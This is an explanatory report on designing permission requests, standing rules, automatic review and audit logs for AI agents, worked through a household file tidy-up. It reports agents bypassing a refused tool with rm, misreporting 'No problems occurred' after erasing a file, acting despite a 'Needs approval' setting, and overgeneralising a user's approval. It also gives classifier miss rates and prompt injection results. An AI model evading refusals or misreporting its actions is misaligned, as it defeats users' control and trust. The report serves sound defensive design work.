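1. If the user can easily undo the action, or if misuse would be no more than an annoyance, grant the permission automatically.
2. Otherwise, if the user starts the action or can alter it, build the permission into a control they already use for the task.
3. If neither applies, ask when the app needs the permission.
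4. If the app must act later, when the user may not be available, ask in advance.

The researchers sorted 83 phone permissions in this way. The last column applies the same categories to the household tidy-up.

| How to grant it | Share of phone permissions | In the household tidy-up |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 55% | Renaming scans, if the product can restore the old names |
| Through a control in the task | 23% | Choosing the Scans folder |
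| With a request at the time | 16% | Opening an email to date a letter |
| With approval in advance | 6% | Searching email during an overnight job |

The percentages reflect the researchers' own judgement, informed by a survey of 3,115 smartphone users about which risks bothered them. The researchers also checked the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and estimated that they would need an average of 0.25 requests per app under the scheme. They didn't test whether the scheme helped people make better decisions.

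Granting permissions automatically still suits agents well, because asking about a harmless action that the user can undo wastes their attention. For automatic permissions, the researchers recommend letting users see which app made a change and reverse it. After the tidy-up, a product could display "The agent renamed 212 files" beside an Undo button. The button must also reverse changes made by scripts.

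### What to include

A useful request answers five questions: which file the action affects, what will happen to it, why the task requires this, whether the user can undo it, and what will happen if they refuse. Suppose the agent wants to open an email to date the undated letter:

| Question | Possible answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which file? | The email you sent to your landlord on 3 June | Harness |
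| What will happen? | The agent will read it, and its text will go to the AI provider | Harness |
| Why? | The letter in Scans replies to this email | Agent |
| Can I undo it? | No | Harness |
| What if I refuse? | The letter keeps its current name, and the other renames continue | Harness |

The harness should supply most of this because the agent's description might not match the tool call it has prepared. *Before an AI agent acts, show me what it can change* (katsudo, 2026) recommends showing details from the pending action beside a readable explanation. katsudo, a co-founder of an AI start-up, offers this as a design opinion, not a tested result. katsudo expects the agent to ask again if it changes any of those details after approval. The harness has to enforce this, because otherwise the user could approve 17 deletions and the agent could add an eighteenth before running them.

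Only the agent can explain why it chose an action, so the request should label the reason as the agent's. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) studied how timing and stated reasons affect people's decisions about permissions, and its title suggests that a reason can influence them strongly. That helps if the reason is true, but prompt injection could produce a convincing false one.

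A permission request should describe what could happen rather than name a technical resource. The Android researchers suggested replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". For an agent, "Filesystem write access" could become "Can overwrite or delete any of the 240 papers". Warnings need words as well as colours, because users can't tell from a red border whether the problem is an overwritten file or a file outside the chosen folder.

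### Rewriting the Codex command

Zhong and colleagues include a Codex request that is hard to judge, even though the change is tiny. The user had asked Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in `foo`, a file just outside the project folder, and Codex asked for permission to run a small script. The table covers each part of the request and the option Codex offered with it.

| Original | What it means | Rewrite |
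|---|---|---|
| `set -e` | Stop if a command fails | Omit |
| A test that `../foo` exists, with an error message | Stop if the file is missing | Omit, and have the harness check first |
| `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` | Replace every "hello" and save over the original file | "hello" becomes "replaced" on line 1 |
| A search of `../foo` for both words | Show the agent the lines that contain either word | The agent will read the changed line |
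| "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i" | Allow later commands that begin with `sed -i` | Allow other edits to this file during this task |

The whole request could then look like this:

> **Change one word in `foo`?**
>
> **File:** `/home/user/foo`, outside the project folder
>
> **Change:** "hello" becomes "replaced" on line 1. The agent will then read that line.
>
> **Agent's reason:** You asked for this replacement.
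>
> **Undo:** You can restore the old version for 30 days.
>
> **If you refuse:** The file will stay as it is, and the agent will ask what to do instead.
>
> [Change the word] [Leave the file alone] [Show command]

Nobody can tell from the command alone that only one word will change, because that depends on what is in the file. The harness could find out by running the command on a copy and comparing the two versions. It could also require the agent to use a built-in editing tool, whose call contains the proposed edit. If it can do neither, it should show a message such as "This command may change other files. The app can't check which ones." That gives the user a better reason to refuse than a summary that might be wrong.

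The original "don't ask again" option is riskier than the edit itself. It refers to a kind of command, and Codex matches such rules by how a command begins, so a user who chooses it to avoid another question about `foo` might also allow edits to unrelated files. The replacement limits the approval to one file and one task.

This request may not be necessary. The user named the file and the change, and a product that kept the old version could make the edit immediately and offer an Undo button. A clearer request is an improvement, but it would still interrupt the user to confirm a change they had just asked for.

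### Rewriting the 18 deletions

Now suppose the household agent has listed the 18 supposed duplicates in a text file and wants to delete them all. The harness might display this:

> Allow this command?
>
> `xargs rm -f < duplicates.txt`
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

The command deletes every file in the list, but the request doesn't show any of their names. Each line needs a different repair:

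| Original | Problem | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow this command?" | It asks about a command the user may not understand | Ask which scans to delete |
| `xargs rm -f < duplicates.txt` | It hides the files and the fact that deletion is permanent | Show the doubtful files and how to recover them |
| "Allow" | It accepts all 18 deletions at once | "Delete selected", with nothing selected at first |
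| "Always allow" | The same command could delete different files next time | Remove this option |
| "Deny" | It doesn't explain whether the rest of the work will continue | "Keep all 4 and continue" |

The new request leaves out the 14 exact copies, which the harness can move to a holding area without asking. The contract is among the remaining four:

> **Delete any of these 4 scans?**
>
> The agent thinks they are duplicates, but they are not exact copies.
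>
> ☐ `scan_0088.pdf`: differs most from `scan_0087.pdf` on page 6 [Compare]
>
> ☐ `scan_0031.pdf`: differs most from `scan_0030.pdf` on page 1 [Compare]
>
> ☐ `scan_0117.pdf`: differs most from `scan_0119.pdf` on page 2 [Compare]
>
> ☐ `scan_0164.pdf`: differs most from `scan_0162.pdf` on page 1 [Compare]
>
> You can recover deleted scans for 30 days. The agent can't open or empty the folder that holds them.
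>
> If you keep these scans, the agent will continue renaming the others.
>
> [Keep all 4 and continue] [Delete selected]

A hurried user who picks the first button will keep a few unnecessary bills but won't lose the contract. Someone who wants to delete a scan has to select it, which gives them another chance to notice what it is. They could still select all four without comparing any, so the recovery period matters even when the request is well written.

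Open WebUI, which makes an interface for AI models, takes a different approach in its guide to tidying a folder. Each action appears on its own card with Allow and Deny buttons. The user can easily reject one action without stopping the others, but the household task would produce 230 cards. The guide also recommends listing duplicates side by side with their sizes before deleting any. Sizes could help with some files, but they wouldn't show which copy of the contract is signed.

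*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people approved many actions beyond the assigned task, even when the requests described them in plain language. The rewritten requests in this section are untested, so a designer should check whether people find the contract.

### When to ask

The best time to ask for permission to delete duplicate scans is after the agent has compared the files and listed the ones it would delete, but before it deletes any. Before the comparison, neither the user nor the agent knows which scans look like duplicates, so the request would be too general to judge.

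People may prefer this timing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. This preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes, but confirming early could at least prevent the agent from building on a bad decision.

While the user decides about the four scans, the agent can continue with the renames, as long as they don't depend on the answer. If the user is away, the request should wait and the agent should leave the scans untouched. The product shouldn't treat silence as approval, because the user may not have seen the request.

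It also helps to combine requests that depend on the same judgement. The four doubtful scans belong together because the user has to compare each with another document. Letting the agent open an email is a separate decision about privacy. If one button covered both, someone who only wanted to delete the bills might also let the agent read their email.

### Alternatives to a pop-up

An interface can show permissions without interrupting the user, for example by displaying "Can change files in Scans" throughout the session. This helps users who want to check the current limits, but people easily overlook it.

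Akhawe and Felt review several early studies of browser indicators. In one, researchers asked 16 people to browse normally, and eye tracking showed that none of them looked at the lock icon or other signs of a secure connection. In another, researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails with links to imitation websites. The sites fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

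These studies tested old browsers, and a user supervising an agent may pay more attention to status indicators than someone shopping online does. Even so, a small label is poor protection against a permanent deletion. It works better for information the user can safely miss for a while, such as the agent's current folder.

Marks on files and folders show the agent's permissions where people decide what to do with their documents. The file browser could show an eye on folders the agent can read, a pencil on those it can change, and a closed lock on those it can't open, such as Scans/Medical. Each icon would need a text label, since a lock might otherwise suggest that the user can't open the folder. A user about to save a bank letter in Scans would see that the agent could read it. But marks only help when the user is looking at the folder, so they can't warn of a sudden request for the password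 file.

Giving permission can also be part of the task. *How to Ask For Permission* describes file choosers, buttons that perform a particular action, and screens where the user can edit a proposed change before accepting it. The list of doubtful scans works like the last of these. When the user selects a scan and clicks "Delete selected", they decide what to do and give permission at the same time, so the product doesn't need to ask "Are you sure you want to allow deletion?"

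Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel a reversible action and a chance to undo it afterward, but didn't test the idea. A countdown might work for a single rename, but before 18 permanent deletions it would mainly protect users who happened to be looking at the screen.

### What a refusal covers

Suppose a user denies an agent's request to delete `scan_0088.pdf`. The user might want the agent to keep this contract, keep every scan that isn't an exact copy, or stop deleting files altogether. A "Deny" button doesn't record which of these the user meant. If the harness applies the denial only to that one command, the agent may try to delete the same file another way.

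In some of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, agents that couldn't use a built-in tool to delete a file ran `rm` instead. An agent trying to finish its task could treat a refusal as a technical obstacle, like a missing program. A refusal should therefore cover every tool or command that would have the same effect on the file.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For the contract, the choices could be:

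| The user's choice | What the harness should block during this task | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep this scan | Any deletion or overwriting of `scan_0088.pdf` | Rename it and delete other scans the user selects |
| Keep all scans that aren't exact copies | Deletion of any scan without an identical copy | Remove the 14 exact copies |
| Stop deleting | All deletions in Scans, including overwriting | Continue renaming |

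The harness can enforce all three because they concern files and effects. It would have more trouble enforcing "Stop judging duplicates by their meaning", since it can't observe how the agent reached a decision. It could still require matching checksums before any deletion, which would achieve what the user wanted.

A text box lets the user explain something the choices don't cover. The Open WebUI guide tells people to deny a strange action and explain why, while the other actions continue. If the user writes "This is the signed copy" about `scan_0088.pdf`, the agent might learn to look for signatures in the other documents. But the explanation is only another instruction in the agent's context, and the agent could ignore or lose it. The harness should protect the file even if the user leaves the box empty.

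A refusal can also stop too much. If refusing one deletion ends the entire tidy-up, the user may learn to click Allow just to get the papers renamed. Before the user chooses, the interface should show what will continue if they refuse, and "Stop the whole task" should be a separate button.

Approvals need clear limits too. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a to-do file, and the agent asks for confirmation. The user replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent then saves a note that the user "prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts". This turns a remark about one minor file into a general preference that could affect later tasks.

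The note wouldn't change the harness's rules, but it could make the agent less likely to ask when the harness leaves that choice to the model. For the household papers, a button labelled "Delete this scan without asking again" would be clearer than a general "Don't ask again". The product should also keep the agent from treating the answer as permission to delete anything else.

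## Replacing repeated requests with rules or automatic review

Even a well-written request is much less effective when the user has already seen dozens that day. Staging and path rules make many requests unnecessary, but some decisions remain, such as whether to delete a scan that isn't an exact copy or run an unfamiliar command. For these, a product can ask the user each time, apply standing rules, predict the answer from the user's past decisions, or have a second model review the action. With a standing rule, the user decides once whether the harness should allow, ask about or deny a kind of action, and the harness applies that decision from then on.

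| Way to decide | Best case for it | What could happen to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The user knows things that no program does | The user recognises it, if they look |
| Standing rules | One careful decision covers every later action, even while the user is away | "Never delete" saves it but also keeps 17 real duplicates; "allow" loses it |
| Prediction | The user doesn't have to write any rules | After 17 approved deletions, the program will probably approve this one |
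| Automatic review | The reviewer doesn't get tired | The reviewer decides whether "remove duplicates" covers this file |

### What a 93% approval rate shows

The reason to ask the user is that they may be the only one who knows the answer. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and receives a request to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender could be a relative or a stranger, and the agent may have no way to tell. Similarly, a program can find the page where two copies of the contract differ, but the user knows whether the signature on that page matters.

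People rarely refuse an agent's permission requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% and suggests that many users were approving requests by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve requests out of fatigue, because most requests are for harmless commands that a careful person would approve too. In an illustrative snapshot that OpenAI published of its own staff's use of Codex, an automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of 720 requests (99%).

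An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The decline during sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who got through more than 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, for example by working faster.

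Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Many of those rejections were probably about the work rather than safety, but they suggest that people respond critically to questions about things they care about. That is a reason to ask users a few substantial questions, such as which of four scans to delete, and to settle the rest without asking.

### Deciding in advance

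A standing rule lets the user decide when they have time to think, and then applies to every later action, including those in an overnight job. It is also predictable. As Anthropic explains, Claude Code checks "deny" rules before "ask" and "allow" rules, so a rule that blocks an action overrides a broader rule that permits it.

A rule works well for the password file because the tidy-up never needs it. Deletions are much harder to cover with a rule, because the user wants to delete 17 scans but keep an eighteenth in the same folder.

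Many people write rules mainly to stop the requests. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A household user who allows Python commands, for example, would have approved `python3 tidy.py` before the agent wrote the script.

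More precise rules take more skill to write. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents in which a model drafts the rules. A user might type that the agent can see their calendar for July, and the system turns this into a formal permission, which the user can review and edit before it takes effect. The system can also draft permissions from a description of the task. Users don't need to learn a rule language, but they still have to notice if a draft covers too much.

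### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Yan tested whether people outside the software industry would be better protected by rules they set themselves. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

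Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Ask each time:** Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review:** A model had judged the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules:** Participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

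The results were bad for the rules:

| | Ask each time | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking each time (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rules cut the number of requests, but once Yan counted the time people spent setting them, the saving was too small to distinguish from chance.

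Most of the rules left the decision to participants. Of the 140 they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants decided on the other 199 themselves and approved 133.

It isn't clear why they approved so many. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the gap, because people with standing rules answered fewer requests than those who decided all 18 actions. Selection explains part of the difference in approval rates. Someone who chose "never" for private information didn't see a request to read their messages, so the people who did see it were probably more willing to agree. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel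 they had already been careful, though there is no way to test this with Yan's data.

The private-information category shows the drawback of "ask" rules. Both actions in the category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the assigned work. Ten people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". "Ask" was a reasonable choice because they couldn't know what the assistant would attempt, but 17 of the 23 who chose it then approved a request to read their private messages.

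Participants also felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a product team that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the difference in protection.

Nobody's money, messages or files were at risk in the experiment, and people might refuse more often when they are. The only overreach action that clearly involved damaging a document was permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants approved 35% of those requests when asked about every action, 36% with automatic review and 59% with standing rules. These rates fit the overall pattern, but they come from a single action.

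Yan initially assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. The later recruits don't seem to have caused the result, since standing rules did even worse among the original 94 participants, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than asking each time. However, only 16 of those 94 used standing rules.

The evidence comparing standing rules with automatic review is weaker. Standing rules blocked 14.5 points less overreach than automatic review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment also didn't test a reviewer that can refuse actions. The model correctly flagged every overreach action, then passed it to a person, who approved it almost half the time. A reviewer that only flags actions still depends on the user's judgement in the cases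 where it was supposed to help.

The four categories were also very broad. "Delete something" covered both a duplicate itinerary the user wanted gone and the old timesheet. Yan suggests more specific rules, based on details like the recipient or the amount, and showing people examples of the decisions "ask" would send back to them. For the household papers, a useful rule would be "Delete a scan only if an identical copy stays in the folder". The harness can check this without understanding the documents. The rule permits 14 deletions and protects the contract.

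A working product would also have to put each tool in the right category. Yan built a classifier for this but didn't use it in the experiment. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Learning from past decisions

If people won't commit to rules, a program could infer what they want from what they have allowed before. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants decided whether it could share particular data with tools for tasks such as booking travel or managing taxes, and each decision could apply once or permanently.

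The researchers then built a model that combined two methods to predict the answers. One gave a language model some of a person's past decisions as examples, and the other used the choices of people with similar preferences.

With no history for a user, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Adding the user's decisions on one to four past queries improved its accuracy by 10.8%, and the final version reached 85.1%. Accuracy was 94.4% on its more confident predictions. A product could act on those and ask the user about the rest, which would spare the user many questions without any setup.

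The paper also reports a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If those refer to decisions to share, about 70% of the decisions in the test must have been yes, so a program that always approved sharing would have been right about 70% of the time. The 66.9% achieved without any history would be slightly worse than that, while 85.1% would be about 15 percentage points better.

The problem is worse for command approvals. A program that approved every Claude Code request would match users' decisions 97% of the time and never block anything. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a permission system. Better measures are how many of the users' refusals the system predicts and, separately, how many harmful actions it stops.

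The predictions were also based on people's choices, which weren't always good. In a quarter of the permission questions, Wu and colleagues included data that the task didn't need. Participants shared such data 78.2% of the time when the assistant presented it as necessary and they believed the assistant. No participant made an appropriate choice about every item. They overshared much more often than they withheld data the task required, so a model that learned these habits perfectly would overshare too.

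Repeated approval can also reflect fatigue rather than preference. Salerno and colleagues found in interviews and a survey that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. If a tired user approves 30 requests to get a job finished, a predictor may learn that they approve of such actions in general, and it would keep approving them even when the user is rested. Anthropic's testers made their worst decisions late in a session, and longer sessions include more of these late decisions.

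Preferences were easiest to predict for tasks where mistakes matter least. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart-home tasks, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. A folder of household papers is mostly finance, with some medical letters, so a predictor would be less accurate there than these overall results suggest.

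In the tidy-up, the user may approve 17 deletions because those files are duplicates. A predictor based only on the kind of action would treat the next deletion in Scans the same way, even if that file is not a duplicate. To distinguish the two cases, it would need information about why the user approved the earlier deletions.

Brigham and colleagues built Janus, a system for comparing permission designs, and tested six permission assistants in three scenarios. According to Yan, one assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

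From tests with three simulated users, Brigham and colleagues conclude that user input can greatly improve privacy and security, that help from a model can reduce the mental effort of deciding, and that no design works best everywhere. Simulation is useful for finding out what happens if someone approves everything or gets tired at a known rate, but it can't establish how tired real people get or whether they would find the assistant's help easier to follow.

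A safer use of past decisions is to suggest a rule and let the user confirm it. Yan gives the example of someone who keeps approving messages to one person. The product could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about others. The user then sees the inferred rule before it takes effect.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, now the default for most Claude Code sessions, the harness goes through three steps when the agent wants to act:

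1. It applies the user's rules. It sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the review.
2. It lets most reads and most edits in the working folder run without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

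As Anthropic first described it, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning at length. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files. The agent therefore can't argue to the classifier that a deletion is safe, and a hidden instruction in a scanned letter can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check looks for such instructions in whatever the agent reads and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any.

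The classifier also tries to assess what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and runs it with `python3 tidy.py`, the classifier considers the script's contents, which a filter that checks only the command would miss.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors with and without the longer second judgement:

| Test | Quick judgement only | Both judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
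| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second judgement makes the system much less annoying but also less protective. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it represents only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could easily have been 10% or 25%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules, so these figures may be out of date.

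In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. "Remove duplicates" could cause the same error.

The later tests were more favourable. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Its performance didn't decline during long sessions, which is the best argument for automatic review.

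However, that comparison used clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show whether a model would be better than a document's owner at noticing that the document is a contract. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default.

In Anthropic's data from real use, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These figures are harder to interpret because they cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. People also chose their own modes, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

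Outside groups have also tested auto mode. It missed 12% of the artificial attack examples used by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after improvements. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injection attacks against each of several Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even with permissions bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves had resisted almost all of them. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test that uses deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what was requested.

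### Auto mode and the household papers

If the agent tried to delete the 18 scans with a shell command, the classifier would probably block it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier's default blocks include irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can clear some blocks by approving the action in specific terms, but "remove duplicates" doesn't name any files.

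The classifier might therefore block the whole command, including the 14 deletions of exact copies. Claude Code tells the agent why, and the agent might move the scans to another folder instead, which would be a good result. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

If the user had listed all 18 files in a message and told the agent to delete them, the classifier would have good reason to approve. It can't open `scan_0088.pdf`, and to protect it from hostile text, it isn't given what the agent read there. It therefore can't discover the signature, which is the reason to keep the contract.

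Anthropic lets the built-in tools edit files inside the working folder without review because programmers can check the edits with version control. The household user has no version history, so the agent could overwrite a text file of notes without review, and the user would have no old version to restore.

The first time the agent uses a file tool to read something outside the folder, Claude Code asks the user. One of the answers sets a standing rule that allows "any reads outside the working directories", even though the question is about one file. A user who picks it so that the agent can find one email has also approved later reads of the password file, unless another rule blocks them.

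Users can also state limits in conversation. If the user writes "Don't delete anything until I've checked", the classifier treats this as a reason to block deletions. But the harness can lose any instruction when it condenses the conversation history, so Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule when users need a guarantee.

### Automatic review in Codex

Codex sends few actions to its reviewer because most run inside its sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran in the sandbox. The reviewer considered the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

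OpenAI describes automatic review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It changes who answers when the agent asks to exceed its limits, without enlarging the sandbox or opening the network. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. The reviewer can therefore make the same kind of mistake about consent as Anthropic's classifier, but only with actions that leave the sandbox.

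This arrangement seems better than relying mainly on a reviewer, because the sandbox still limits what most commands can reach if the reviewer misses something. In the household tidy-up, though, the deletions would happen inside the sandbox, where the reviewer wouldn't examine them, so the user would still need staging or a separate copy of the folder.

### Review without the user's knowledge

A reviewer changes what a permission setting means, and the user may not know it is there. Michael and Roesner examined this by comparing research proposals with products. They surveyed 21 systems that let users influence an agent's permissions and classified them by three steps:

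- **Specification:** how the user states what they want, such as by choosing from a menu or writing a sentence.
- **Derivation:** how the system turns that into an internal policy. It might follow a fixed translation, have a model interpret the sentence, or predict the policy without asking.
- **Enforcement:** how the system applies the policy, for example with ordinary code, a model's judgement or a question to the user.

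A product can give the user plenty of control over one step and very little over another. A user can clearly specify "Keep anything signed", but if a model turns that into code that looks for the word "signed" in file names, even perfect enforcement won't protect a signed document named `scan_0088.pdf`.

Of the 21 proposals in the survey, 12 tried to reduce the user's work. Eleven based their rules on formal methods, which give a rule a precise meaning that software can check, and 12 did not rely on a model for enforcement. No proposal did all three, but the survey covered work available by early summer 2026 and may have missed newer systems that do.

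Michael and Roesner tried five products in May and June: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting and offered no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings for the browser. ChatGPT could open Gmail there without the approval it needed elsewhere.

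The most troubling case was Claude's chatbot, where each permission could be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's technical log listed the action as not requiring approval, and Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the user's request.

Michael and Roesner concluded that a model had reviewed the action instead of the user, who wasn't told. They couldn't see inside the product, so the exact mechanism is uncertain, but the label was plainly wrong. Although an email draft is harmless, the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to ask them first, and they had no way to make sure it did, short of blocking the tool.

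Codex handled this better by making automatic review a separate setting, which was off by default and which the user could turn off again at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have it review shell commands and still make decisions about email themselves.

### What has changed since the walkthrough

Anthropic now names automatic review in more of its products. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a menu in the browser extension and the desktop app with three modes: "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". According to the guide, the automatic mode checks each action and may block it, while the skip mode has no automatic check. These names are much clearer than "Needs approval" was.

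Automatic review has also become the usual setting. It is the default in the extension's Cowork side panel, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A model will therefore make most of these decisions for users who never open the menu.

The new menu doesn't show that Anthropic has fixed the problem Michael and Roesner found, because they tested the permissions of individual tools in the chatbot, while the guide covers browser actions. Someone would have to repeat their test to find out whether "Needs approval" now always produces a request.

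Some actions need the user's approval in every mode. In the browser, Claude must ask before entering potentially sensitive information. For Cowork, *Modes and Governance*, a training course that relays Anthropic's guidance, says that the user must always click "Allow" before files are permanently deleted, even in Skip mode. That would give the household user a chance to stop the contract from being deleted, if the request made the contract easy to find.

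### Dividing the decisions

These methods work best on different decisions, so a product can combine them. For the household papers, the division could look like this:

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open the password file | A "never" rule | The task has no use for it |
| Remove the 14 exact copies | A rule that compares checksums | A program can verify that an identical file remains |
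| Run an unfamiliar script on the staged files | Automatic review, inside a sandbox | The user is unlikely to understand the code |
| Delete the 4 scans that aren't exact copies | The user | Only the user knows what the documents are for |

The system could use prediction to suggest new rules after several tidy-ups, but the user should confirm each one. The automatic reviewer should be able to refuse an action outright, because Yan's participants approved many of the actions that a model had correctly passed to them. When the reviewer passes a decision to the user, the request should include what triggered it, for example "This script deletes files you didn't mention".

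The interface should also state which decisions a model is making. For example, it could show "A second AI model checks commands and can approve them without asking you" beside the mode's name. The user could then decide on deletions personally and leave scripts to the second model. Codex's session-wide setting didn't offer that choice when Michael and Roesner tried it.

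## Recording what the agent did and withdrawing access

Rules and automatic review make most decisions for the user, so the user doesn't see most of the agent's actions as they happen. After the tidy-up, the household user needs to find out which files the agent read and changed, which attempts the user or the system refused, and what the agent can still do. They also need a way to end its access.

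### The agent's summary and the system's record

An agent usually finishes with a message such as "I renamed 212 files and removed 17 duplicates." The message can explain what the agent was trying to do, but it is weak evidence of what happened, because the model writes it from its context. If a script did the work, the context may contain only the command and its printed output. The harness may also have condensed the early part of the session, and a hidden instruction in a scanned letter could tell the agent to leave something out. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

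A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't report an effect that never entered its context. The record therefore has to come from the software that carries out the actions. The harness and the file system capture different parts of the session:

| Source | What it could contain if a script did the tidy-up | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | "Renamed 212 files and removed 17 duplicates" | Anything the agent missed, forgot or misreported |
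| Harness log | The command `python3 tidy.py`, the text it printed and who approved it | The files the script opened or changed |
| File-system record | Every path the script opened, renamed, deleted or failed to open | The agent's reasons, and which contents went to the model |

A script that compares checksums opens all 240 scans without sending their contents anywhere. A user who saw only the file-system record might think that the AI provider had received every document. The harness assembles each request to the model, so it can record what it sent. A permission surface needs both records to show what the agent opened and what left the computer.

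### Logging refusals and rule changes

YoloFS, the experimental file system, keeps a journal of staged changes and permission events. Whenever it blocks an access or asks the user about one, it records the path, whether the agent tried to read or write, and the result. It also records each change to a permission rule.

Suppose the renaming script tries to open the password file, and the user chooses "Deny and do not ask again". The review would list the renames, the refused read and the new rule. Without notes of the refusal and the rule, it would show only harmless renames, because a refused read doesn't change any files. The agent can also use the notes, for example to work out why its script failed.

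YoloFS doesn't record reads that its rules allow without asking. If the user has set the Scans folder to "allow", the journal won't show which scans the agent opened. That may suit programmers, since a single command can open thousands of files, but someone who wants to know whether the agent read a particular letter can't find out from the journal.

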